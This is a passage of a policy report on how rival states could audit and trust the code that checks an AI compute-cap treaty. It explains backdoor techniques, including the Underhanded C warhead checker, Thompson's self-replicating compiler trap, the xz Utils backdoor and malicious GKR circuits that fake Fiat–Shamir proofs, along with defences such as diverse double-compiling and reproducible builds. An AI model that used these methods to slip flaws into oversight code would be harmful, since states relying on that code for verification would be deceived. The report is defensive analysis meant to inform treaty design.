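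The program therefore checks where the peaks are in the left half of the spectrum but hardly checks how high they are. A host country could leave a little plutonium in a fake warhead and add another radioactive material with strong peaks in the right half, so that the fake would also pass a separate check on total radiation. Åkesson simulated 1,000 crude fakes, each with 10% of the genuine material. Many failed, but the host country could test its fakes in advance and present the best one.

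### What reviewers might have noticed

Craver explains that the rest of the code is a standard way to compare spectra, so a reviewer who misses the confusion over `float_t` will find nothing else suspicious. The mistake is also a missing line, which is harder to see than a wrong one. Åkesson notes that the program breaks on 32-bit x86 Linux, where `float_t` has yet another meaning, so testing it on several kinds of computer might have exposed the flaw. Languages such as Rust check types across files and would reject this particular trick.

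The contest showed that a planted flaw can be realistic, short and deniable at once. It did not measure how often reviewers miss such flaws, because the judges knew that every entry contained one and had no clean programs for comparison. NTI said in its announcement of the result, *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, that no standards existed for writing or reviewing arms control verification code.

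Some flaws depended on the computer rather than the warhead. One entry failed if the system clock went backwards during a scan, and two others failed if the number of available processors changed. Inspection experts told the organisers they could not rule out such tampering, because of who would have physical custody of the machines. An inspected state that ran an enclave on its own server would also have custody, and could give a false time to any program that relied on the host's clock.

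An inspecting state might also want to plant a flaw, so that the program leaks the other side's records. In an earlier Underhanded C Contest, entrants had to write code that leaked information to an eavesdropper.

### A compiler that adds the flaw

Even a perfect reading of the source code will not reveal a flaw that the compiler adds. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how to hide one in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His method works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing compiler to build the next version.

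1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises one particular program and adds a flaw to it. Thompson's example was the Unix login program, which would then accept a second, secret password.
2. The attacker adds code that recognises when the compiler is compiling its own source, and inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the new compiler.
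4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source. The source is now clean, but whenever anyone compiles it with the installed compiler, the new compiler contains both changes again.

Such a compiler could recognise the compute-cap program and replace 10²⁵ with 10²⁶. If both states compiled the agreed source with it, they would get the same faulty program and the same hash. The attested hash would match theirs, and the enclave would report a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations as compliant.

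In 2005, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that A is the suspect compiler, S is its published source, and T is an unrelated compiler for the same language. The tester first confirms that A, when it compiles S, produces an exact copy of itself, and then takes three more steps:

1. Compile S with T to get a compiler B. Its machine code will differ from A's, because T translates programs in its own way, but B should behave as S specifies.
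2. Compile S with B to get a compiler C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B both do what S specifies, so they produce the same output when they compile S, and C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, C will lack them and the two files will differ.

T can have bugs, or even traps of its own, as long as it compiles S correctly and does not contain the same trap as A. Compilation must also give the same result every time, so it can't insert the current date, for example. The tester also has to trust the computers and the program that compares the files. Two rival states could meet the condition about traps by each supplying a compiler, since they would be unlikely to plant the same trap. But a match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so the test would not detect the ordinary compiler bugs that Tan and colleagues collected, which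 are in the source.

### How xz Utils acquired a backdoor

An attacker used the build process of xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, to add a backdoor. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to the backdoor in the two newest versions of xz. On some Linux systems, it could let the holder of a secret key run commands without logging in.

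Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to the project in 2021. In 2022, several accounts posted messages complaining that the project's only maintainer was too slow and urging him to share control. Investigators later suspected that these accounts were fake. Jia Tan gradually took on more work and by 2023 was publishing new versions.

Most of the backdoor was inside compressed files that looked like test data. Jia Tan put the instructions for extracting it in a build script that was in the packaged releases but not in the public code repository, so a reviewer who read all the source in the repository would never have seen the script. If two states had compiled the same packaged release, their hashes would have matched despite the backdoor, so they would also have needed to check that the package contained only what their reviewers had read.

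Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor before it reached most stable Linux systems, but he noticed it because it slowed down SSH logins. Treaty parties can't rely on a similar sign, since a flaw planted in a comparison might not slow the program.

### A program designed for false proofs

Some proof systems allow sabotage that leaves the program's output correct. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to attack proof systems that combine GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer, with the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Unlike Solana's flaw, this attack works even if the developers leave nothing out of the hash that produces the verifier's challenges. The attacker does need to be able to design the program whose output is being proved.

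Normally a prover cannot prepare for the challenges, because they depend on a hash of the program and other data. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) describes a malicious program that takes its own hash as a secret input and calculates the challenges itself. It then arranges its internal steps so that the ones the verifier examines look correct, and the verifier accepts a false claim about the output. Switching to another ordinary hash function doesn't help, because an attacker can construct a suitable circuit for any hash function, as *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) notes.

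An attacker can build such a flaw into a useful program without changing its normal results. A sabotaged compute-cap program would still add up the records correctly and output "fail" for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations whenever a tester ran it. A formal proof that the program followed its specification could also be valid. Yet the inspected country could still produce a zero-knowledge proof that the output was "pass". Reviewers would have to notice the extra code, but a hash function might not look out of place in a program that checks signatures and commitments.

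The main defence is to make the Fiat–Shamir hash more complex than the program being checked, so that the program cannot compute it. The company Polyhedra, whose proof system Expander was vulnerable, quickly released a patch based on this suggestion from the three researchers. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a second version of the defence a month later.

*Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues, 2025) describes three protections in Google's Longfellow, which also uses GKR. Longfellow proves one specific type of computation, uses a hash more complex than the circuit, and adds extra work to each hash. The review finds these protections adequate, but three of its four authors work for Ligero Inc., and Longfellow builds on the Ligero proof system. Longfellow also adopted a defence from the fourth author, Yogev.

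A fixed circuit for a compute cap could use the same protections. They would be harder to apply to a GKR-based zkVM, which is meant to run any program, including one that calculates hashes. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) examines similar limits for R1CS, the constraint format Circom uses, so the question extends beyond GKR.

Experts disagree about the practical danger. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations "highly contrived" and expects no real attacks to follow. The cryptographer Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that developers were unlikely to choose a program with this trap, because others would probably be more efficient. He worried more about implementation bugs. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) supports that view, since the firm found ordinary Fiat–Shamir bugs in six systems a year later, including Expander. But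 Ran Canetti, another cryptographer, considers the attack serious because someone could slip the malicious code into a complicated program. Canetti's concern is more relevant to a treaty, because a rival might write the program and would not care about efficiency.

### Telling malice from error

The Orchard flaw was one wrong function call. Published accounts treat it as an honest mistake, but a saboteur could have written the same line. A missing constraint is the easiest kind of sabotage to pass off as a mistake, because most known circuit bugs are missing constraints.

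Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator starts with a 10% suspicion that a flaw was deliberate. If 95% of honest circuit bugs are missing constraints, and saboteurs choose a missing constraint 90% of the time, finding one changes the suspicion to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095.

The type of bug has told the investigator almost nothing. Other evidence may tell more:

- **Parts with no innocent purpose.** The hidden program inside xz's test files could not have been a typing error.
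- **The author's other work.** Jia Tan also added a single stray full stop to an xz build file, which silently switched off a security feature. On its own, this would look like a slip. Next to the backdoor, it looks like sabotage.
- **Several details that the flaw happens to need.** Åkesson chose his program's smoothing steps so that the misread numbers would still give usable results. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they look planned once someone has found the flaw.
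- **Who can use it.** Anyone who understood the Orchard flaw could have exploited it. A state might prefer a backdoor that needs a secret key, as in xz, so that its rival couldn't use it too, but a hidden key is much harder to explain as a mistake.

A saboteur can sometimes hold a secret key to a flaw and still plausibly deny having planted it. Dual_EC_DRBG was a US government standard for generating random numbers, which the National Security Agency (NSA) helped develop. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict the numbers. Nobody could tell from the constants whether this had happened. Reviewers should therefore ask how any unexplained constants in a treaty's code were chosen.

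### What deniability does to a treaty dispute

Suppose the inspecting state finds a missing constraint in a part of the compute-cap circuit that the other side's engineers wrote. It may reasonably suspect sabotage. The engineers will say they made a mistake, whether or not that is true. If the mistake was honest, they may have no way to prove it, especially since the witnesses in past proofs are secret.

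Cankaya's dilemma about whether to treat technical faults as cheating also applies here. If the inspecting state accepts every explanation, a saboteur risks nothing worse than an embarrassing repair. But a state that wanted to leave the treaty could make a deniable false accusation by presenting an ordinary bug as proof of bad faith.

Knowing who wrote the flaw would not show whether anyone had used it. A state could find its rival's honest mistake, keep quiet, and use it to hide violations, while a planted flaw might never produce a false pass. The states could therefore agree in advance to treat as doubtful any verdict that a flaw could have changed, whether or not the flaw was deliberate. They could still investigate sabotage, but they would not have to agree on a motive before dealing with those verdicts.

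## Who can audit the code when the two sides distrust each other?

Because either side could plant a flaw in the compliance-checking code, each state will want to audit the code independently. But a state that finds a bug that causes false passes could keep it secret and use it to break the treaty. The closest precedent is nuclear arms control, where scientists have spent more than thirty years trying to build a measuring device that a warhead's owner and a foreign inspector can both trust.

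### When does it pay to report a bug?

Under a mutual treaty, a bug that causes false passes could help either state exceed the compute cap. Suppose one state finds such a bug and must decide whether to disclose it. In this invented example, it values an unnoticed violation of its own at 10 and one by its rival at −30, because it fears the rival's AI more than it wants extra computation.

| What the finder does | If the rival would not have used the bug | If the rival would have found and used it |
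|---|---|---|
| Reports it | 0: both keep to the cap | 0: the repair stops the rival |
| Keeps it secret and complies | 0: both keep to the cap | −30: only the rival exceeds the cap |
| Keeps it secret and uses it | 10: only the finder exceeds the cap | −20: both exceed the cap |

If q is the chance that the rival would find and use the bug, using it secretly is worth 10 − 30q on average. Reporting it is worth 0, so reporting is better if q is more than 1/3. In this table, keeping the bug secret without using it is never better than reporting it, although a state might do so to keep the option of cheating later.

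A risk of exposure makes reporting more attractive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a whistleblower or an intelligence agency reveals the cheating, and that the state would then lose 50. Using the bug is then worth 10 − 5 − 30q, so reporting is the better choice if q is more than 1/6. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose could therefore encourage states to report bugs, even if no whistleblower ever looks at the code.

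Governments already decide whether to report flaws in ordinary software or keep them secret. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying, then warned Microsoft after losing control of its attack code. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the stolen code in WannaCry, a malicious program that hit unpatched computers in about 150 countries.

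Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders find and publish about 6% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. If q were that low, the state in the example would keep its bug. But the estimate predates AI auditors and leaves out flaws that others found but kept secret. Two states searching the same short program are also more likely to find the same bug.

Unequal access to AI auditors makes it more tempting for the side with better auditors to keep a bug secret. If its models find far more bugs than its rival's do, it can be fairly confident that the rival will miss that bug.

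The incentives are different for other bugs. A state should nearly always report a bug that causes false alarms, because it could be the next to face a false accusation. If a bug leaks the inspected state's records, the state with more valuable secrets has more reason to report it. Any report also casts doubt on earlier verdicts, including those about the reporting state, so the treaty should make clear that reporting a bug is not evidence of having used it.

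### What a warhead's owner and an inspector need to check

The warhead checker in the Underhanded C Contest was fictional, but researchers have built real devices of this kind, called information barriers. They measure a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only "pass" or "fail". *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) distinguishes two checks on such a device. In certification, the host (the warhead's owner) confirms that the device does not reveal secrets. In authentication, the inspector confirms that it works as specified and that nobody has altered it to give false results.

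The two checks conflict once the device has measured a real warhead. The host will worry that the device still contains secret data and won't let the inspector take it away, so the inspector can't take apart the machine that produced the result. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that after thirty years of research, no system had satisfied both sides.

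Inspectors have good reason to insist on authentication. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a warning that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection can design a machine that "always gives you a green light".

An enclave on the inspected state's server has the same problem, because the state won't hand over a server that has processed its secret records. A zero-knowledge proof avoids much of this problem, because the inspecting state doesn't need to examine the machine that made the proof. Both sides can keep copies of everything the proof depends on, including the circuit and the verifier's code, and study them for as long as they like.

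### Making a device behave the same way in tests and in use

Tolk warns that performance tests will not detect a "hidden switch", which makes a device work correctly in tests but lets an adversary change the result in real use. The Trilateral Initiative, run by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1996 to 2002, tried to design around this problem. Its aim was to let the IAEA check plutonium from weapons without learning how the weapons worked.

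*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a device that checks whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the mass is above an agreed threshold. The software must be as short as possible and stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Operators can enter input only by pressing a few switches.

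The device has an open mode, in which inspectors measure unclassified material and see all the data, and a secure mode, which shows only yes or no. Separate electronics control the security and connect to the measuring equipment only to switch its power. The equipment therefore receives no signal showing which mode is on, so the mode can't trigger a hidden switch. Something else still could, such as a feature of the radiation that only real warheads produce.

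American researchers built and demonstrated two prototypes in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Secure mode gave no diagnostic information, so the researchers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes only to the host, through a one-way connection that would assure inspectors that the host wasn't tampering with the device. Compliance-checking code for an AI treaty would need a similar compromise, because detailed error messages could leak records, but an honest state needs to know why its run failed.

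Inspectors also lacked realistic test objects, because they could not independently examine classified parts. Langner and colleagues discuss an electronic tool that imitates a detector's signals, which would let inspectors test the device without relying on the host's material. Testing would be easier under an AI treaty, because the inspecting state could invent as many chip records as it liked. They would need to look genuine, because sabotaged code could detect a test from an unusual date or a serial number that no real chip has.

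### Who should build the device?

The Trilateral Initiative's experts considered two plans. The IAEA could build the device and let both states review it, but the review might take 18 months. Or the states could build several copies, and the IAEA could take one away to examine and keep the others under seal. The experts thought the second plan was more workable, but the governments ended the project before settling how to authenticate the equipment. Scientists demonstrated a later prototype in 2009.

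Taking devices away for inspection works best if the host can't predict which ones the inspectors will choose. Suppose the host supplies ten devices and rigs one. The inspectors pick five at random to take apart, then pick one of the other five for the real measurement. They have a 50% chance of finding the rigged device and only a 10% chance of using it for the measurement. Rigging more devices doesn't help the host, because the chance that the inspectors miss every rigged device and then use one falls to about 9% with two rigged and 5% with three.

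These figures assume that the inspectors' laboratory can recognise a rigged device. According to Tolk, random selection is impossible once a device has measured anything secret, so the inspectors have to choose before then. Random selection also only helps against tampering with individual devices. A bug in the shared design would be in all ten devices, just as a bug in a compliance program would be in every copy.

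Tolk also recommends buying hardware and software, including compilers, anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which copies to alter. States could buy servers for an AI treaty this way, which would make it harder for a chip maker's government to single them out for tampering. It would not help against a flaw in every chip of a given type, such as AMD's microcode flaw.

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, tried joint development instead. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that they agreed on one design and each built a prototype. The initiative's aim fits the definition of equipment authentication in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*. Under that definition, both sides must approve a device as meeting an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information and limited to agreed tasks.

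They tested both prototypes in a mock inspection in June 2009. To avoid spreading weapons secrets, Norway played the nuclear power, Britain played the inspector, and the "weapon" contained radioactive cobalt. Both prototypes worked. The design lets inspectors ask the host to replace any module before use and then check the one removed. After use, inspectors can examine every module except the data processor, which runs the code. But in the exercise, the host supplied the inspection equipment and nobody authenticated it.

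Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a December 2010 exercise hosted by Britain. For security reasons, the British team would not provide plans of the building or explain how the weapon's container was made, so the Norwegian inspectors could not work out whether the host could fake a measurement. Inspectors of an enclave could have the same trouble if they knew the code but not how the inspected state had set up the server.

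By 2015 the two countries had developed the device to measure plutonium. They tested it on real samples at Dounreay in Scotland, improved its accuracy, and tested it again on internationally recognised standard samples. But they described it as a research tool and said using it in real inspections would be challenging. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, adds that researchers had not explored many possible approaches.

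### Are old chips easier to trust?

The UK–Norway team wrote its software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. Ada is easier to read, but a compiler has to translate it into the processor's instructions. Assembly code corresponds closely to those instructions, so a reviewer can compare the two while relying less on a complicated tool.

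Kütt and Glaser simplified the processor as well. An earlier American system used Windows XP, and their own team's 2015 device ran Linux on an 866 MHz processor with a proprietary design. Their 2019 device uses an Apple IIe, whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s, runs at about 1 MHz and has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have mapped the 6502's whole circuit from photographs and built a working copy out of separate transistors.

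Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such an old chip. It has so little computing power that hiding a backdoor in its software would be extremely difficult. Its makers in the 1970s are also very unlikely to have built in a weakness that would defeat a device nobody had yet designed.

The device compares a warhead's radiation with a template, a measurement from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It sorts the radiation into 12 energy ranges and computes

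χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the count in range *i* and Tᵢ is the template's count. If the template has 400 counts in one range and the new measurement has 440, that range adds 40²/400 = 4 to the total. A genuine warhead should give a small total, and the two sides would have to agree on the largest one that passes.

Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured another 150 times. The two sets of results were clearly separate. They estimate that a real inspection would take two to three minutes. The program is only about 4,000 bytes long, so two rival teams could realistically check every byte.

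The researchers did not test the device on a warhead, and they had not yet shown that an inspector could confirm that a particular 6502 chip was genuine. They planned to compare chips with the known design using X-ray microscopy, or to find a way to confirm the chips' age. The device also needs a trustworthy template, which is secret.

A 6502 could handle only a very simple version of the compute cap. If adding one record took 200 processor cycles, ten billion records would take about 23 days. Checking one signature could plausibly take 30 million cycles on such a small chip, so ten billion checks would take about 9,500 years. But if each AI chip signed only a final total, a run on 10,000 chips would need 10,000 checks, which would take about three and a half days. Negotiators who want code and hardware that both sides can inspect may therefore have to simplify the records as well as the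 rule.

### Four ways to organise the audit

The table compares four possible arrangements for an AI treaty, which could be combined. Each faces the same four problems: chip makers keep much of their firmware secret, one side may control the companies that make the chips, one side may have better AI auditors, and a rival may learn from an audit how to attack.

| Arrangement | Secret firmware | Chips from one side's companies | Unequal AI auditors | Teaching a rival to attack |
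|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint development | Remains secret unless the chip maker takes part | No help | The weaker side benefits if its partner shares its findings | High risk, because the teams see each other's methods |
| Separate national audits | Each state sees only what the chip maker shows it | The maker's home state may see more | The stronger side can find bugs and keep them | Low risk, because each state keeps its methods private |
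| Neutral body | May get access under secrecy rules | Could examine randomly chosen chips | Can run the same tools for both sides | Some risk, because spies may target its files |
| Open publication with bounties | Remains secret | No help | Outsiders may find what the weaker side misses | High risk for widely used code, low for code that only the treaty uses |

Joint development helps both sides understand the code and settle disagreements about the specification early. This is probably its main benefit, since people who write a program together can also share a mistaken assumption and so miss the same bugs. The joint review that Harack and colleagues propose has the same strength and weakness. Each state would still want its own experts to search the finished program for bugs in private.

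If the two states audit the code separately, each can easily hide the bugs it finds. They could reduce this problem by exchanging cryptographic commitments to their lists of bugs and revealing the lists only after both commitments have arrived. Neither state could then wait to see which bugs the other had found before deciding what to report.

The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many bugs remain. If one state reports 12 bugs and the other 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the second state found half of the first state's bugs. If it also found half of all the bugs, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different bugs, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if both states use similar tools, because they will tend to find the same easy bugs, or if a state reports its easy finds and withholds the subtle ones.

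A neutral body would be most useful for auditing firmware, because a chip maker might show it source code that it would never show a rival government. It could also run AI auditors from both sides on the same code and give both states all the results. But it would have to recruit highly skilled staff, and its list of unrepaired bugs would be valuable to any state that could steal it. The chip maker's home government might also forbid the company to cooperate. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so this is a more serious problem for China than for the United States, unless China uses its own chips and the Americans have to trust those.

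Open publication has precedents in arms control. The software for the UK–Norway device is open source, and Kütt and Glaser published their designs and measurements. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes the team's 2015 device as a cheap platform that others could use to compare approaches, and not as a tool for measuring real warheads. An AI treaty could go further and pay outsiders for each bug they find.

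Bounties would encourage independent researchers to report bugs but would hardly influence a government. A state could value a secret way to break the treaty far more than any reward, and might outbid the bounty to buy a researcher's discovery. National laws could also restrict reporting. Since 2021, Chinese rules have barred people from giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker, and have required makers to report flaws to the government within two days. A treaty with China would probably need to exempt its code auditors from these rules.

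For a small circuit that checks a compute cap, it seems best to publish the circuit and have each country audit it separately. A rival would learn little of use elsewhere, because no other system would depend on the circuit. Enclave firmware, however, runs on the same AMD and Intel chips that are used in servers all over the world. A flaw that a rival found while auditing the firmware could help the rival break into banks, companies and government offices, so the chip maker's home state would have a strong reason to refuse the audit. This is a reason to use zero-knowledge proofs instead of enclaves where possible.

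### Matching the audited source to the running program

An audit is of little use if the audited code is not the code that runs. For example, from 2010 a centre in England examined the code in equipment that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, made for British networks. Huawei paid for the centre, but the centre's staff had British security clearance. In 2018, the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it had examined was the code running in the networks.

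A reproducible build solves this problem for software whose source is available. It means that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file, bit for bit. For a treaty, the procedure would be:

1. The states agree on the source code, the compiler, the libraries and all the settings, and each keeps a copy.
2. Each state compiles the program on its own computers.
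3. They compare the hashes of the results. If the hashes differ, they look for the cause before anyone uses the program.
4. The inspecting state checks the attested hash or the verifying key against its own build.

Compiling the same source code twice often gives different results for harmless reasons. A compiler may insert the date, the name of a folder on the programmer's computer, or a list of files in whatever order the computer found them. Any of these differences changes the compiled program's hash, and the hash alone can't show whether the cause is harmless or a backdoor. Developers therefore use a fixed date, sort the files and compile with an identical set of tools. Several people independently build each release of Bitcoin Core, the main software for the Bitcoin network, and publish signed hashes of the result.

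The states would have to check everything the attested hash covers. If an enclave protects a whole virtual machine, that can include its operating system, which then has to be reproducible too. With Groth16, the states would have to rebuild the circuit and also check the record of the set-up.

Even when the hashes match, the program may have bugs or the compiler may contain a backdoor. Reproducible builds let the states test the compiler for backdoors by diverse double-compiling.

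Firmware is the hardest code to audit. A chip maker might let auditors read its source code in a secure room, but they could not check that it matches the firmware on the server unless the company also let them compile it. Even if the compiled code matched the firmware, the auditors would still have to trust the chip that ran it.

### Can both sides audit the chips?

Baker and colleagues call untrusted suppliers a severe security challenge for enclaves on AI chips and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. They suggest that researchers develop open-source designs for the chips' security features, have many experts examine them, and then persuade chip makers to adopt them. This would let both sides read the designs.

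They would then need to check that the finished chip matches the design. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to determine whether a scan of a chip matches the code that describes its circuits. Kütt and Glaser proposed a similar check for the 6502, but Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. The scans would also have to cover enough chips to make tampering with the rest risky. Selecting chips at random would help, as it does with information barriers.

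The two sides could instead leave the AI chips as they are and rely on the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose. Both sides would vet the taps, and a small group of computers that both sides physically secure would analyse the recordings. The taps could be simpler than the chips they monitor, and the states could choose the designs, buy parts anonymously and take random samples apart before using the rest. The analysis software would still need an audit, and it would probably be much more complicated than a program that adds up chip records.

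Cankaya's rule bars software that is neither domestic nor formally verifiable. The rule would exclude most existing firmware, but it would allow a small published circuit if each state wrote its own verifier or formally verified a shared one.

Baker and colleagues recommend attack exercises, which they suggest could be done by companies, by intelligence agencies or through a contest run by NIST. Intelligence agencies may well have the best people for this work, but they have the strongest reasons to keep any bugs they find secret. A public contest with a deadline would give other researchers a chance to find the same bugs, so each agency would know that a bug it hid might not stay secret for long.

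## What limits the damage when a bug gets through?

Even after thorough audits, the checking code may contain a bug that causes false passes. Two states could limit the harm by running a second program on the same records, by measuring something physical that doesn't depend on the code, and by agreeing in advance how to repair the code and re-check old verdicts. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from software experiments and cryptocurrency.

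### Do separately written programs fail separately?

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other, and a system compares their results. If two programs each miss 5% of violations and fail independently, only 0.05² = 0.25% of violations will get past both. But programmers who find the same parts of a problem difficult may make the same mistakes, which would make the figure higher.

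In the best-known experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

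Six of the programs never failed, and another 17 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, there would have been joint failures on about 127 inputs.

Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Two teams writing a compute-cap program could likewise both make the mistake of storing the total as a 32-bit number.

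The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a "casual programming process", a small problem and too few acceptance tests. They argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are quite different. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part. It used a development method close to the critics' own and again found that failures were not independent. This is one side's account, but the NASA result is a strong reply.

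In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests were written in three programming languages, by agents using models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures, since 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

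When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that had caused more than half of all failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their programs failed on the same inputs.

### What a second checker adds

For the compute cap, suppose there is a 1% chance that the specification is wrong in a way that lets a violation pass, and that each program misses a violation 5% of the time. With one program, the chance of a false pass is

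1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95%.

If two programs both have to output "pass", and their own mistakes are independent, it falls to

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05² ≈ 1.25%.

This is five times the 0.25% that full independence would give, because both programs follow the same specification. A third program would reduce the chance of a false pass only to about 1.01%. If the two programs missed the same violation ten times as often as they would if their errors were independent, roughly the excess Knight and Leveson found, the chance would be about 3.5%. The excess may differ for other problems, but a second checker would be useful in either case.

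A second program can also cause more false alarms. The table assumes that each program independently rejects 2% of compliant runs, and that the specification causes no false alarms.

| Rule for a "pass" | Chance of a false pass | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 5.95% | 2% |
| Both of two programs | 1.25% | 3.96% |
| Either of two programs | 10.65% | 0.04% |
| At least two of three programs | 1.72% | 0.12% |

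Accepting the verdict of two out of three programs looks like the best compromise, but a state might refuse to be outvoted if the program its own experts wrote reported a violation by its rival. The states could instead use two programs, require both to report compliance, and investigate any disagreement rather than treat it as a violation.

Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results, which was safe because it stopped the trains. A treaty has no equally safe response when its checking programs disagree, because "pass" could let a violation through and "fail" could mean accusing an innocent state. The treaty would need a third verdict, such as "unresolved", with a deadline for finding out which program is wrong.

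Investigators can find the mistake without seeing all the records. If the programs disagree about a total, the inspected state can compare their subtotals for the first half of the records, then keep halving the part where they first differ. With twelve billion records, 34 halvings are enough to find the first record that the programs treat differently. The state could then show the investigators that record and the two running totals.

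### How blockchain networks combine proofs

Cryptocurrency developers have similar reasons for wanting a second checker. In his 2022 slides *Hardening rollups with multi-proofs*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote that one project's circuits contained 34,469 lines of code and would not be free of bugs "for a long long time". He proposed using more than one proof system, with people stepping in if the systems disagree.

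Base, the network whose SP1 program used an outdated table of charges, has used enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs together since May 2026. Base's *Proof System* explains that a result becomes final after seven days if it has only one kind of proof, and after one day if it has both. During the wait, anyone can recompute the result from the network's public data and dispute it. A zero-knowledge proof can override a false result from the enclave.

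A treaty could not rely on a waiting period like this. Only the inspected state has the records, so nobody else could recompute the verdict during the seven days. It would be safer to require both proofs from the start, with a different program behind each, because a faulty program can produce a valid proof of a wrong result. An audit competition entry by Brainiac5 (2026), *zk proof executor derives blobbasefee from base s da footprint header field*, reports another case of this, in which Base's proving program followed a different rule from the network itself. On the test network, one accepted proof was enough to make the result final after the wait.

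The code that verifies proofs can have bugs too, so *Multi-Verifiers as a Hedge Against Validating Bridge Implementation Vulnerabilities* argues for using several verifiers as well as several proof systems. This would take fairly little work under a treaty, since each state could write its own verifier for the same proof. Several verifiers would not help if the circuit were wrong, because every correct verifier would accept the same proof of a false claim.

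### What Zcash's turnstile can show

Zcash's turnstile stops more ZEC from leaving a pool than has entered it. It uses only the public amounts that enter and leave the pool, so the missing constraint in the Orchard circuit could not affect it.

The turnstile could not detect counterfeit coins that stayed inside Orchard. It also could not detect thefts that used the bug to take another user's coins, because a theft does not change the total. OSV suggests that this might have made theft more attractive to an attacker than counterfeiting. The victim would notice only when they tried to spend the coins or saw that somebody had already spent them.

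Coins have to pass through the turnstile to move from Orchard to its replacement, Ironwood. Galaxy Research reports that by 30 July, two days after the move began, Ironwood held roughly 410,000 ZEC and Orchard still held about 3.29 million. Most of the money has moved since then, with no known shortfall.

ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* explains that the move will never reach 100% because some coins are permanently inaccessible. Suppose users have lost the keys to 100,000 ZEC. A counterfeiter could withdraw 100,000 fake ZEC without leaving anyone else short. Successful withdrawals by every other user would show that at most 100,000 counterfeit ZEC had left the pool, but wouldn't prove that there were none. ZODL also warns against treating the share of coins that have moved as a check on the money supply. The turnstile enforces the limit whether or not people move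 their coins.

### Could chip counts or power meters do the same for compute?

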